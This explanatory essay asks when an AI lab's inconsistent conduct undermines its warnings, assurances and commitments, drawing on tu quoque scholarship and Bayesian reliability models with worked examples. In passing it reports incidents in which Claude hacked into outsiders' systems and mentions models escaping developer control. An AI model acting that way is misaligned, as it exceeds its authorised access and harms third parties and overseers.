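# When does an AI lab's inconsistent conduct weaken its safety arguments?

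## What is the hypocrisy objection, and which safety claims is it aimed at?

A handful of companies, known in the field as labs, develop the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. The best known are OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. Several of their leaders warn that the technology they sell could end in catastrophe, including human extinction. The same companies promise safeguards and tell the public that their current models are safe enough to use. Critics often respond with the hypocrisy objection, which uses a lab's conduct as an argument against its safety claims. Whether the objection is sound depends on which claim the critic is answering and what the critic thinks the conduct proves.

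A prominent example is *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a short open letter published on 18 November 2026, the day before shares in Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, began trading. In it, a group of scientists, lawyers, writers and technologists accused Anthropic of racing to be the first to build recursively self-improving AI (AI that does the work of building better AI) while warning that it could escape human control. They added that the company had "quietly weakened its safety pledges", had lobbied for regulation that serves its own interests, and was using its reputation for safety to court investors and staff. From these accusations they concluded directly that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

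The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised the letter and supplied some details, which *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) summarised. Anthropic pitches self-improvement to investors as a core advantage. In February 2026 it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which ties its safeguards to its models' capabilities, and dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The organisers also say it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

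The letter has an odd mix of signatories, including the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the Nobel economist Oliver Hart and several Fields medallists. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and thinks superintelligent machines may well kill everyone, signed. So did Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible. *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (Frank, 2026) reports about 430 signatories by the evening of 19 November, and the organisers' newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), put the figure above 1,000 five days later. The hypocrisy objection can also be made against the letter, since some signatories run or fund AI businesses and Verdon is an accelerationist complaining about racing. But anyone who thinks Anthropic's conduct cannot refute its warnings should not expect Verdon's views to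 refute the letter.

The verdict "not a safe AI company" is also ambiguous. It might mean that Anthropic's work endangers people, that the company has not earned its reputation, or that nobody should take its word. None of these meanings implies that self-improving AI is harmless. The letter's complaint about racing is most persuasive to readers who think the warning is true.

### Four kinds of claim

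"Safety claim" covers at least four things that a lab may tell the public, and the objection works differently on each.

A **warning** is a claim that AI development carries serious danger. One example is the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a one-sentence appeal from 2023 to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief operating officer, and Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, both signed it. The environmental campaigner Bill McKibben did too, and three years later he also signed the letter against Anthropic. His two signatures are consistent because he can accept the warning and still condemn the people who issued it.

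An **assurance** is a claim that a lab's own models or practices are safe enough. For example, after Claude hacked into outsiders' systems in several incidents, Anthropic wrote to Congress that the cause was best understood as misconfiguration and that the incidents were not evidence of "misaligned goals" in the model. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts how the company later walked the letter back.

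A **commitment** is a public statement of what the lab will or will not do. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that labs let independent evaluators work inside them with the same access as employees. OpenAI's Sam Altman responded within hours by pledging that "we will do the same" (quoted in Grech 2026, *Dario Is Right*).

A **policy proposal** is a claim about what governments, or all labs together, ought to do. For example, in autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, and strong public support. Peng Zhang, chief executive of the Chinese developer Z.ai, was the only company leader to sign among the eight developers in the institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence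 Statement* (2025). Six employees of Anthropic, five of Google DeepMind and four of OpenAI signed, but the leaders of those companies did not.

Suppose all four companies are handing AI research over to AI systems as fast as possible.

Inconsistent conduct is no evidence that Google DeepMind's warning is false. If anything, the danger grows, since one more company is in the race. An outsider might start to wonder whether Ibrahim meant the warning, but her sincerity is a separate question from whether it is true.

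The objection has more force against Anthropic's letter to Congress, because outsiders cannot rerun the company's investigation. They have to trust that its engineers looked hard and reported honestly, and people in a hurry with a product to protect have a motive to settle for the convenient explanation. Even so, racing is weak evidence that this explanation was wrong, and the company's own retreat from the letter is much better evidence. The objection would be stronger still against a broader assurance, such as "we develop our models with care", because that claim is about the conduct itself and enough haste would make it false.

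Racing does not break OpenAI's commitment to give evaluators access, because a lab can do both. OpenAI would break the commitment only by keeping evaluators out or giving them less access than it promised. If Altman had promised to pause, the same racing would have broken that promise immediately.

A company like Z.ai can want a ban that binds everyone and still keep building until the ban arrives, just as a person can vote for higher taxes without voluntarily paying extra. Lobbying against a rule the company claims to want would be harder to explain, and critics have accused Anthropic of something close to this over a leaked draft bill.

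These distinctions matter in current disputes. In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, published nine examples of Anthropic's conduct that he found hard to reconcile with its message, and Amodei replied at length. The examples included deals for $500 billion of computing power and heavy internal spending on speeding up AI research. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei answered that these were ordinary business and came before the call to slow down. The timing is a fair reply if Calvin was testing a policy proposal, since a lab can't violate a proposal before making it, though it can by continuing the same conduct afterwards. It is a weaker reply if he was testing the warning, which is older. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) cites a 2023 text in which Anthropic already named "the use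 of advanced AI in AI research" as something that could accelerate catastrophic risks.

### Inconsistency and hypocrisy

Critics tend to conflate two kinds of inconsistency. One is inconsistency between statements, where a speaker says two things that cannot both be true. In a looser sense, this also includes telling one audience something that would undermine what the speaker tells another.

Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, makes the looser charge that Anthropic's executives "wear two faces", warning the public of extinction while boasting to investors of their lead in self-improvement. These two statements do not contradict each other, because a technology can be both dangerous and lucrative. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also warned investors, in its prospectus, that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks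 to humanity". Tegmark's institute has a somewhat better example in a leaked investor presentation from 2023, which advertised an algorithm for "AI self-teaching" in the same year as the public warning. But the presentation would contradict the warning only if the company had told investors that the danger was small.

Inconsistency between words and deeds is looser than contradiction between statements, because a deed is neither true nor false. People call a deed inconsistent with a speaker's words when it breaks a promise the speaker made, falls short of a standard the speaker endorsed, or makes little sense for someone with the speaker's professed beliefs. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Soares (posting as So8res, 2026) makes the third charge. He has no confident answer to whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone on the ground that you would do it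 more safely than your rivals. But he argues that anyone who does so has a duty to do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to require it, and that Anthropic's leaders are not acting like people who see their situation that way. His criticism of their conduct depends on their professed worldview being roughly right.

Neither sort of inconsistency is hypocrisy by itself. Scientific American's *The Truth about Hypocrisy* defines a hypocrite as someone who fails to live by the precepts he or she seeks to impose on others, but that definition also covers people who are merely weak. The article gives the example of a father who smokes a pack a day and tells his son not to smoke. If he says it with a cigarette in his hand and adds that he wishes he had never started, his words and deeds conflict, but he deceives nobody. If he instead hides his smoking and lets the boy believe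 he quit years ago, he is a hypocrite in the full sense, because he presents himself as living up to the standard.

The MisAnthropic signatories seem to have recognized that they needed this element. They open the letter by granting that Anthropic's rivals are racing too, but object that Anthropic "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company". The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) likewise opens with the gap between the company's branding and its conduct. Anthropic would be unlikely to deny the branding, since Daniela Amodei stressed the company's "safety-first" culture on stage on the morning of the share sale.

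The company disputes that its conduct falls short of its standard. Dario Amodei calls its strategy a "race to the top". He argues that a careful company has to be at the frontier to pull the others up, so being there is part of the standard. He also points to costly decisions, such as holding back a model called Mythos for four months, as *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports. If he is right about the strategy, much of what critics call hypocrisy is a disagreement about what a responsible company would do. Even if he is wrong, it could be an honest mistake rather than hypocrisy.

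A lab that raced just as hard but never mentioned safety would escape the critics' charge of hypocrisy, and the public would be no better off. This is a weakness in the charge, which depends on how a company presents itself rather than on how much danger it creates. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, made an accusation that is true or false however the companies present themselves when he said that they are "gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

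### Three readings, and a fourth

When the son answers "But you smoke a pack a day!", he could be making any of several points.

On the **logical reading**, he means that his father's argument fails, or that its conclusion is false. Logicians use the term *tu quoque*, Latin for "you too", for answering a claim by pointing to the speaker's own inconsistency. Read this way, the reply looks hopeless, since tobacco's effect on the lungs does not depend on who describes it. *Scientific American* observes that in practice the son's reply nullifies the father's position, as though he had never spoken, rather than defeating it. Few critics would say so outright, but the matching reply to a lab would be that self-improving AI cannot be dangerous because the lab warning about it is also building it.

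On the **evidential reading**, the father's smoking is evidence about what he believes or knows, and therefore about whether his claim is true. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of such evidence. It is the probability of an observation if a hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Suppose the hypothesis is that the father believes smoking is harmful. If fathers who believe this smoke nearly as often as fathers who don't, the ratio is close to one and the son has learned almost nothing. If believers smoke far less often than non-believers, the ratio is far below one and the son has good reason to doubt that his father means what he says. The father's belief is good evidence about tobacco itself only if he is well informed. Lab staff know things about their own models that outsiders don't, so their beliefs may be useful evidence about those models.

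The same act can also count in a speaker's favour. The father said that smoking is addictive as well as harmful, and *Scientific American* argues that his own smoking supports the claim about addiction, since he knows the harm and carries on anyway. This argument assumes that he does know the harm, which a suspicious son would question. The labs could make a similar defence. Amodei has written that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom, and a company that races despite its fears would illustrate his point, provided the fears are real.

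On the **trust-based reading**, the son decides to rely less on his father's word where he cannot check it, but he draws no conclusion about tobacco. His decision is based on source reliability, the probability that a speaker's report depends on the truth rather than being made regardless of it. Suppose the father who hid his habit now says that there are no cigarettes in the house. He would say so whether or not it was true, so the son learns nothing from hearing it. The statement isn't evidence that there are cigarettes either, so the son has to go and look. He never needed his father's word on the dangers of smoking, because he can ask a doctor.

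Anthony Aguirre, the Future of Life Institute's president, comes closest to this reading when he writes that Anthropic's safety commitments "are not worth the blogs they are posted on". Critics can also distrust a lab without accusing it of lying. Dave Karpf, a scholar of political communication, is willing to grant for argument's sake that Amodei's concern is genuine. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he still objects to letting the industry police itself, given that Amodei's company is winning the race.

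Some critics make a fourth claim, that a hypocrite has no right to lecture. The son may accept that tobacco kills, that his father believes it, and that his father is honest, but still not want to hear it from him.

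## Can a lab's conduct refute its argument?

Logic textbooks usually class the son's reply as a fallacy of relevance, because his premise has no bearing on his conclusion. Kaptein (2002), in *Tu Quoque?*, describes the mistake as confusing the truth of a statement with facts about the person making it. He finds that most such replies also make a second mistake, inferring what people ought to do from what somebody does. The father can accept everything his son says about his habits and answer that he ought to stop too.

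The same goes for labs. If OpenAI and a monastery published the same argument word for word, its premises would be equally true or false and would support its conclusion equally well.

Hitchcock, in *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, rejects the textbook verdict and would take tu quoque off the list of fallacies. He argues that a fallacy has to be a mistake people actually make, and that in real disputes they mostly use tu quoque to press an opponent to explain an apparent inconsistency. His classic example comes from Richard Whately's logic textbook of 1826. Critics accuse a sportsman of barbarity for killing hares and trout for fun, and he asks them, "Why do you feed on the flesh of animals?" His critics now have to find a relevant difference between killing for sport and killing for food, though his question doesn't prove that hunting is fine. Perhaps they can find one, since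 the logician Augustus De Morgan thought the two cases were not parallel.

John Woods and Douglas Walton similarly said in 1977 that a charge of inconsistency can sometimes shift the burden of proof. Govier notes in *Worries About Tu Quoque as a Fallacy* (1981) that they did not explain what separates good charges from bad ones. Her own attempt starts from the same two facts as the textbook fallacy, that someone advocates a principle and does not follow it. She infers that he does not take the principle seriously, and then that others need not take his advocacy seriously. She concludes that any reason people have to follow the principle "does not presently come from" him. She admits that none of these steps is airtight.

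One of her cases shows how limited the conclusion is. In 1978, Calgary's outdoor workers went on strike for seven weeks and settled for a raise of about 8 percent, after aldermen told them that wages had to stay down to control inflation. A year later, the aldermen voted themselves a 48 percent raise. The workers then had good reason to stop taking the aldermen's advice on wages, but they had learned nothing new about inflation. Likewise, someone who stops treating Anthropic's word as a reason to fear self-improving AI still has all the other reasons, however strong or weak they are.

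### Aikin's five schemata

The fullest map of these arguments comes from Aikin (2008), in *Tu Quoque Arguments and the Significance of Hypocrisy*, who builds on Govier and gives each pattern a label. TQ1 is the textbook fallacy:

1. A speaker advocates a plan on the basis of some claim.
2. The speaker does not follow the plan.
3. Therefore the claim is false, or the plan is not worth following on the basis of the speaker's advocacy.

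The mistake is in the first half of that conclusion. The second half is more reasonable than one would expect from part of a fallacy, since it is close to what Govier defends. A critic who says that Anthropic's support is no reason to back a bill may be right, but needs further argument to show it.

In TQ2, the critic infers that a speaker is insincere because what he says doesn't match what he does. Since nobody can be an authority on a matter without being sincere about it, the critic concludes that the speaker is not an authority here. The inference to insincerity is the weak point, because it depends on the principle that actions speak louder than words. Aikin takes this principle to mean that someone who urges a plan and doesn't act on it either isn't committed to what he says or is really committed to the opposite. That is too strong, because sincere people often fail to act out of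 weakness, and Aikin goes on to repair the principle.

With TQ3 the critic makes the same argument about a third party. Aikin imagines someone who praises Al Gore's film about global warming and is told that Gore travels by aeroplane. Many arguments about labs take this form, because the people quoting the labs are often legislators, journalists and campaigners. Suppose a senator defends a bill by citing Dario Amodei's warnings, and an opponent points out that Amodei's company is racing. In Aikin's schema, the opponent concludes that the senator's proposal is not well supported. This follows only if she relied on Amodei alone. If she can also cite a scientist who doesn't run a company, the opponent needs a different objection.

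TQ4 is about the speaker's competence in a whole area of life rather than on one piece of advice. Here the father warns his son off cigarettes, and the son replies that his father drinks too much and chases women. The father hasn't contradicted himself, but he has a poor record on how to live, which includes whether to smoke. TQ5 applies the same reasoning to an authority the speaker cites. Aikin's example is William Bennett, a conservative moralist who turned out to gamble heavily. Aikin thinks gambling has too little to do with honesty, loyalty and courage for the habit to discredit what Bennett said about them.

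A critic who uses TQ4 or TQ5 has to define the relevant area honestly. A lab that leaves customer records on an unprotected server has a poor record in computer security, which bears directly on its assurance that nobody can steal its models. A lab that trains on pirated books may deserve a lawsuit, and outsiders may wonder whether it will obey other inconvenient laws, but the piracy is very weak evidence about whether its biologists can design a good test. Critics can make the two failings look alike by calling both a matter of "responsibility". Aikin also doesn't say how bad a record has to be before the speaker loses authority, and his schema needs an answer.

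In his sixth schema, a speaker's failure to follow a plan is evidence that the plan is unworkable. The first five instead test whether a speaker's inconsistency leaves any reason to take their word.

### When the charge is fair

Aikin's repairs amount to four conditions for a fair charge of inconsistency. The first is that the circumstances must be similar in the ways that matter to the reason behind the advice. In his example, a small child who has to be in bed by 7:30 objects that his father stays up much later. The father isn't applying a double standard, because adults need less sleep.

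Suppose a lab wants a law against releasing any powerful model before outsiders have tested it, while its own staff have been using an untested one for months. The lab may answer that it hasn't released anything. That answer is fair if the law is meant to prevent misuse by customers, but it fails if the law is meant to prevent a model from escaping its developers' control, because the model could escape while only staff are using it. A critic who alleges a double standard therefore has to check the lab's stated reason for the rule as well as the rule itself. Even when the allegation is correct, Aikin says, it counts against the speaker's trustworthiness and doesn't directly bear on whether the claim is true.

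The conduct also has to be regular to be good evidence that a lab is insincere. A vegetarian who gives in to temptation and eats ribs once can admit she was weak without giving up her view, but if she eats them every week, it becomes hard to believe that she holds it. Similarly, one late safety report is poor evidence of insincerity, but a late report with every release is much better evidence. The MisAnthropic signatories meet this condition fairly well because they list several kinds of conduct.

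Weakness of will is an odd excuse for a company, because companies usually plan and review their decisions before acting. Anthropic removed its unilateral commitments to pause only once, but it did so by rewriting a policy document, and a decision like that reveals more about a company's intentions than a single lapse reveals about a vegetarian who eats meat once. Companies do have another excuse that individuals rarely have, which is that the people who write a safety policy may not be the people who ignore it, and both groups may be sincere. In that case outsiders should worry more about the company's competence than its honesty.

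Third, the words and the conduct have to be close in time. Aikin gives the example of an atheist whose opponent says he can't mean it because he was once an altar boy. He was a child then, and people change their minds. The investor presentation that advertised "AI self-teaching" meets this condition because it dates from the same year as Anthropic's public warning about such work. A lab that once favoured publishing its models and now warns against it would have a good defence, as long as it no longer states its earlier view. If an old promise is still on its website, the lab is in effect still making it, so this year's conduct is close enough in time to be inconsistent with it.

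Finally, a hypocrite has to pose as a model of what she preaches. Anthropic does, since its "race to the top" depends on other companies copying it. But this condition only helps to decide whom to call a hypocrite, not whom to believe. If a rival that doesn't pose as a model assures the public that its chatbot can't help a poisoner, and its conduct suggests that nobody checked, the public has no more reason to believe it than to believe Anthropic in the same position.

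Matthews, in *Attacking authority*, adds that the speaker must be allowed to explain, a requirement that critics of labs often skip. The audience may stop accepting a claim on the speaker's word only after the speaker has failed to explain the inconsistency away and the failure has no innocent explanation. He gives the example of an Australian marketing executive whose television interviewer spent ten minutes inviting him to boast about how well advertising changes behaviour. Near the end, the interviewer asked whether advertisers shared the blame for a rise in teenage smoking. The executive denied any real link, and then had to reconcile that denial with what he had said in the first ten minutes.

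A lab would be in the same position if it told customers that its model does the work of an expert chemist and told regulators that the model gives a would-be poisoner no meaningful help. It might have a good explanation, such as a filter that blocks dangerous questions. Without one, regulators no longer have reason to rely on its assurance. Matthews concedes that the executive may have lied, in which case his earlier boasts are the better guide to what he believed about advertising. Regulators could likewise infer what a lab believes about its model from its sales material.

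### Does the charge add anything once the argument is on the table?

Even a fair charge of inconsistency can seem irrelevant if a lab lays out its argument in full and a critic can find nothing wrong with it. Aikin takes this objection seriously and grants that people losing a debate like to change the subject to their opponent's character, which makes public discussion nastier for everyone.

He answers that inconsistency is "meta evidence", meaning evidence about the quality of an argument rather than about its subject. If someone doesn't follow the plan they argue for, their case may be weaker than it seems. They may have cherry-picked their evidence or ignored objections that any specialist would raise. Outsiders would struggle to notice, because a bad argument in an unfamiliar field looks much like a good one.

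How far this answer works depends on what the outsider can inspect. If a lab reports that its new model cannot help anyone make a nerve agent, a careful reader can check whether that conclusion follows from the tests in the report, and perhaps repeat a few of them, without considering the lab's conduct. But she can't see any tests that the lab ran and left out, so the report could mislead her even if every sentence in it were true. Evidence about what sort of company wrote it is therefore useful to her. She would need that evidence much less if she had the lab's complete records.

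Woods (2007), in *Lightening up on the Ad Hominem*, explains that omissions matter so much because new evidence can always overturn a conclusion in everyday disputes, so a case is only as good as its treatment of the opposing evidence. He imagines Harry, a smoker, urging Sarah not to smoke. When she points out that he smokes himself, she may suspect that his real view is milder than the one he stated, such as that only heavy smoking is bad. She may think that if his case is too weak to persuade him, it wouldn't persuade any reasonable person. Or she may doubt that he believes what he is saying.

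Critics who tell a lab "but you're building it yourselves" could also mean any of these things. They may suspect that the lab holds a milder view than the one it states, and this suspicion deserves more attention than it gets. A lab might sincerely believe that advanced AI is very dangerous in other people's hands and fairly safe in its own. That warning differs from "AI development carries serious danger", and readers would want to know which one the lab means.

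According to Woods, Sarah's remark means that Harry needs a stronger case than she would otherwise have asked for, though nothing has shown that he is wrong. Woods is also struck by how often people in Sarah's position keep talking, and even accept a bare reassurance from the person they have just accused. He thinks they are judging the person's face and voice, which most liars control poorly. However well this works in person, it works less well when the reassurance is a written statement that several colleagues have edited.

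All of this assumes that the speaker wants to be believed on his own authority. The preacher in Mizrahi (2010), in *Take My Advice—I Am Not Following It*, certainly did. Lee Jang-rim told his followers that the world would start to end on 28 October 1992, and many of them quit their jobs, sold their homes and gave their assets to his church. It later came out that he held $800,000 worth of bonds that would not mature until 1995. His followers had nothing to go on except his word, so the bonds would have been an excellent reason to keep their houses. (A court jailed him for fraud.)

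Mizrahi argues only that when an expert's conduct conflicts with her advice, it is no longer imprudent to ignore the advice. This seems too cautious for the preacher, since the bonds cast doubt on the prophecy as well as on the advice to sell up. But Mizrahi is right that such a speaker can get around the problem by pointing to independent sources. If a doctor who smokes hands over the Surgeon General's report, her own smoking no longer matters. Labs can do this with their warnings, because many people with no AI company have issued the same ones. It will be harder with an assurance about a model that only the lab's own staff have examined.

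### "You would do the same"

Some charges of inconsistency concern what someone would do in different circumstances, rather than anything they have done. Anderson, Aikin and colleagues (2011), in *Tu quoque arguments, subjunctive inconsistency, and questions of relevance*, call these subjunctive tu quoque arguments. An everyday example is "If you were in their place, you'd be singing a different tune." Both sides can use them in disputes about AI. A critic can tell a lab's researcher, "You wouldn't call the model safe if you didn't own shares in the company." The researcher can tell the critic, "You would release it too if you had three rivals a month behind you."

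Anderson and colleagues judge such remarks by asking whether the imagined position is a better one to judge from. A football fan who defends his team's dirty play would probably condemn it if he supported someone else, and he would be better placed to judge it because he would be neutral. They cite a 1954 study in which Dartmouth and Princeton supporters interpreted the same game in ways that favoured their own side. But an opponent of the death penalty might demand it if someone murdered her child, and her demand would be weak evidence about what is just, because grief distorts a person's sense of proportion.

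The remark about shares is like the football case, and it has some force. The researcher's retort is closer to another of their examples, a general on trial for firebombing civilians who says the enemy would have done the same. What people would do under pressure is different from what they would endorse. The critic could admit that she would release the model and still think that doing so would be wrong. She might add that this is why she wants a law to remove that pressure.

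In a commentary published with the paper, the philosopher Christoph Lumer argues that none of these are good arguments. Showing that two of someone's views conflict doesn't show which one is false. The researcher who says "safe" now and would say "unsafe" without his shares could be wrong either time. The critic therefore needs a premise that one situation is better for judging than the other. If this means that the better situation guarantees a correct answer, the premise is false. If it means only that the better situation improves the odds, the conclusion no longer strictly follows, and Lumer thinks that nobody could establish those odds without already knowing which answers are correct. He also points out that the researcher can deny that he would change his mind, and that the researcher is likely to know this better than the critic. Lumer thinks a tu quoque is at best a legitimate request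 that an opponent make his views coherent.

The authors' reply includes a nice counterexample. Someone claims that Odysseus never gets home, and a friend answers that he would say otherwise if he had read to the end. We can see that finishing the book puts a reader in a better position to judge, even if we don't know what happens to Odysseus. Similarly, we don't need to know whether the model is safe to see that a financial stake can affect a researcher's judgement, since there is evidence of this from many other fields. But Lumer's criticism does limit what the critic can conclude. The researcher's shares are a reason not to rely on his or her confidence, but not a reason to think that the model is unsafe.

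### When the conduct is one of the premises

Kaptein considers tu quoque a fallacy only when the disputed statement is not about the speaker. If the statement is about the speaker, the speaker's conduct can refute it. For example, someone who says that all human beings have some trait is wrong if he lacks it himself. Suppose an Anthropic executive argued that competition makes it impossible for any lab to hold back a finished model. Critics could answer that Anthropic held back Mythos for four months, and one exception is enough to refute a claim about every lab.

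Conduct can also change what people owe each other. As Kaptein points out, a seller who never delivered the goods can't demand payment by appealing to the principle that contracts should be kept, because the buyer can accept that principle and still owe nothing. When Altman pledged that OpenAI would "do the same" as Anthropic and let independent evaluators in, he may have meant it as part of a bargain. If so, and if Anthropic then kept evaluators out, OpenAI could fairly say its own obligation had lapsed.

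More often the premise is a prediction about the lab's behaviour, such as "we will hold back a model that fails this test". Suppose a lab argues that its next model will not help anyone make a biological weapon. The argument has four premises, each with an invented probability:

1. The test catches any model that could give such help (0.95).
2. Outside evaluators run the test properly on the final version (0.95).
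3. A model that the lab holds back stays out of the hands of thieves and rogue employees (0.90).
4. The lab holds back any model that fails the test (0.95).

If all four premises are true, the conclusion follows, because the model either passes, and so lacks the ability, or fails and stays contained. If the premises are also independent, the probability that all four hold is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95, or about 0.77, which is already lower than most people would guess from the separate numbers.

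Now suppose the lab releases a different model that failed its test, and an outsider lowers her estimate for the fourth premise to 0.60. The product falls to 0.49, so an argument that looked fairly strong is now about as likely to be unsound as sound. She has not committed a fallacy of relevance, because the fourth premise is about the lab's conduct.

This undercuts the argument but doesn't show that its conclusion is false. The figure of 0.49 is the probability that all the premises hold, and the model might be harmless even if one fails, perhaps because it is bad at biology. Suppose the model has an even chance of being harmless if any premise fails. Then the probability that it helps nobody falls from about 0.89 before the lab broke its rule to about 0.74 afterwards. The risk more than doubles, from 0.11 to 0.26, but the conclusion is still more likely true than not.

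The damage would be greater if the lab ran the test itself, because the second premise would then also depend on its conduct. An outsider who doubts that the lab keeps its rules may also doubt that it tests honestly. With both premises at 0.60, simple multiplication gives 0.31. That is probably too low, because a lab that is honest about one is likely to be honest about the other. If the two premises were always either both true or both false, the figure would be 0.51.

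Anthropic's case for being at the frontier depends partly on its own conduct. Amodei's "race to the top" makes sense only if Anthropic is more careful than the companies that would otherwise lead, so evidence of carelessness would weaken the case for Anthropic building the technology. But to refute the premise, the MisAnthropic signatories would have to show that Anthropic is no more careful than its rivals, and the fact that it races isn't enough to show that.

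## How far should inconsistent conduct move an outsider's belief?

An outsider who can't check a lab's claim has to decide how much to trust the lab's word, and how much less to trust it once the lab does something that seems inconsistent with the claim. Philosophers and psychologists who study testimony usually treat both decisions as problems in Bayesian reasoning. A person starts with a probability for some hypothesis (her prior), learns something new, and multiplies her odds on the hypothesis by the likelihood ratio of what she learned.

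The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proposed a simple model of this kind in 2003, and *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) compares it with its main rival. In the model, a source is either reliable or unreliable. A reliable source always reports the truth, while an unreliable one makes this particular report with probability q, whether or not it is true. The outsider assigns probability r to the source being reliable.

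Now suppose a lab warns of serious danger. If the danger is real, the warning could have come about in two ways. The lab may be reliable, with probability r, in which case it is certain to warn. Or it may be unreliable, with probability 1 − r, in which case it warns with probability q. If there is no serious danger, a reliable lab would not have warned, so the warning must have come from an unreliable one. In symbols:

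P(warning, if the danger is real) = r + (1 − r)q

P(warning, if there is no danger) = (1 − r)q

Dividing the top line by the bottom one gives the likelihood ratio of the warning:

(r + (1 − r)q) / ((1 − r)q)

If r is 0, the two lines are equal, so the ratio is 1 and the warning should not change an outsider's belief. As r approaches 1, the lower line approaches 0 and the warning comes close to proof.

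### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. An outsider thinks there is a 0.30 chance that AI development carries serious danger. She gives a certain lab a 0.70 chance of being reliable, and she puts q, the chance that an unreliable lab would issue a warning, at 0.5. The probability of a warning is then 0.85 if the danger is real and 0.15 if it isn't, so the likelihood ratio is about 5.7. Her prior odds were 0.30 to 0.70, or 0.43. Multiplying them by the likelihood ratio gives odds of 2.43, or a probability of 0.71.

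Then she learns that the lab is racing. For simplicity, a reliable lab here means a sincere one that knows what it is talking about. She thinks a sincere lab would race with probability 0.80, since it could have reasons to race despite its fears, and an insincere one with probability 0.95. Her new r is (0.70 × 0.80) / (0.70 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.95), or 0.66. Putting that into the formula lowers her belief in the danger to 0.68.

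Suppose she learns instead that the lab secretly opposed a rule that would have bound all its rivals equally. A sincere lab has much less reason to do this, because it can't argue that its rivals would have pulled ahead. She puts the probability of such opposition at 0.10 for a sincere lab and 0.50 for an insincere one. Now r falls to 0.32 and her belief to 0.45.

| What she knows besides the warning | r | Likelihood ratio of the warning | Belief in serious danger |
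|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.70 | 5.7 | 0.71 |
| The lab races | 0.66 | 4.9 | 0.68 |
| The lab secretly opposed an equal rule | 0.32 | 1.9 | 0.45 |
| Both | 0.28 | 1.8 | 0.43 |
| The lab is certainly unreliable | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

Racing does little to lower an outsider's belief in the lab's sincerity because 0.80 and 0.95 are close together. The strength of the evidence doesn't depend on how bad the conduct is. Racing might well do more harm than one piece of secret lobbying and still be weaker evidence of insincerity. A critic who wants racing to count for more has to argue that a sincere lab would be unlikely to do it.

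In the last row, the outsider is certain that the facts had no bearing on whether the lab warned her. Her belief returns to 0.30 and no lower, because the reasons she had before the lab spoke still stand. Discrediting the warning removes its support for her belief but gives her no evidence against it. A critic who goes from "they don't mean it" to "so there's nothing to worry about" needs further evidence to get below 0.30.

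Philosophers call this kind of reply undercutting rather than rebutting. Bondy (2015) argues in *Virtues, Evidence, and Ad Hominem Arguments* that attacks on a speaker are often legitimate, and that ordinary thinking about evidence is enough to explain why, without a special theory of intellectual virtue.

The same doubts also limit how far a lab can persuade outsiders. In *Argument Content and Argument Source*, Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009) imagine a source with a 0.6 chance of being reliable, reporting evidence to a listener whose prior is 0.5. As the evidence strengthens to a likelihood ratio of about ten trillion, the listener's belief levels out at about 0.8, because the source may not be passing on real evidence. So a lab whose honesty is in question gains little by announcing more impressive test results, and would do better to let somebody else run the tests.

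### When belief can fall below the starting point

The floor at 0.30 depends on the assumption that an unreliable lab is equally likely to warn whether or not there is danger. Some sources are worse. A used-car dealer who praises one car over another may be steering the customer towards the one he most wants to get rid of, in which case the customer should favour the other. Merdes and colleagues call these sources anti-reliable, and the rival model, by the philosopher Erik Olsson, allows for them.

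A lab's warning is evidence of safety only if the lab is more likely to warn when there is no danger, and it is hard to see why it would be. It is slightly more plausible that an assurance could be evidence of danger. An unreliable lab might give emphatic assurances with probability 0.9 about models that worry it and 0.6 about models that don't. An outsider who knows the lab is unreliable should then be a bit more worried after hearing one. But a critic has to argue that the lab behaves this way, since bad character alone doesn't imply it.

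Conduct can also be direct evidence about safety, apart from its effect on the lab's credibility. Suppose a lab assures the public that a model is safe but forbids its own staff to run it on the company's network. If a lab would do that with probability 0.05 when the model is safe and 0.30 when it isn't, an outsider who began with a 0.70 probability that the model is safe should drop to 0.28. The preacher Lee Jang-rim's bonds were evidence of the same kind, at least for anyone who thought he had inside knowledge. The floor therefore applies only to the effect of a lab's words, and conduct that reveals what insiders know can take belief below it.

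### Would the lab have said it anyway?

So far q has been 0.5, but labs make some statements almost automatically and others only reluctantly. *A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to probability for forensic science, notes that a witness may be more likely to give a false report in one direction than in the other. For example, nearly any company with a product to sell would say that the product is safe, so q for a routine assurance is close to 1. Few would volunteer that their model had helped testers to plan an attack, so q for that admission, which lawyers call a statement against interest, is close to 0.

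The next table compares the trusted lab from the example with the same lab after outsiders learn of its secret lobbying. The prior stays at 0.30, whatever the lab claims.

| Kind of statement | q | Belief if r = 0.70 | Belief if r = 0.32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admission against interest | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| Statement it might or might not make | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| Routine assurance | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.39 |

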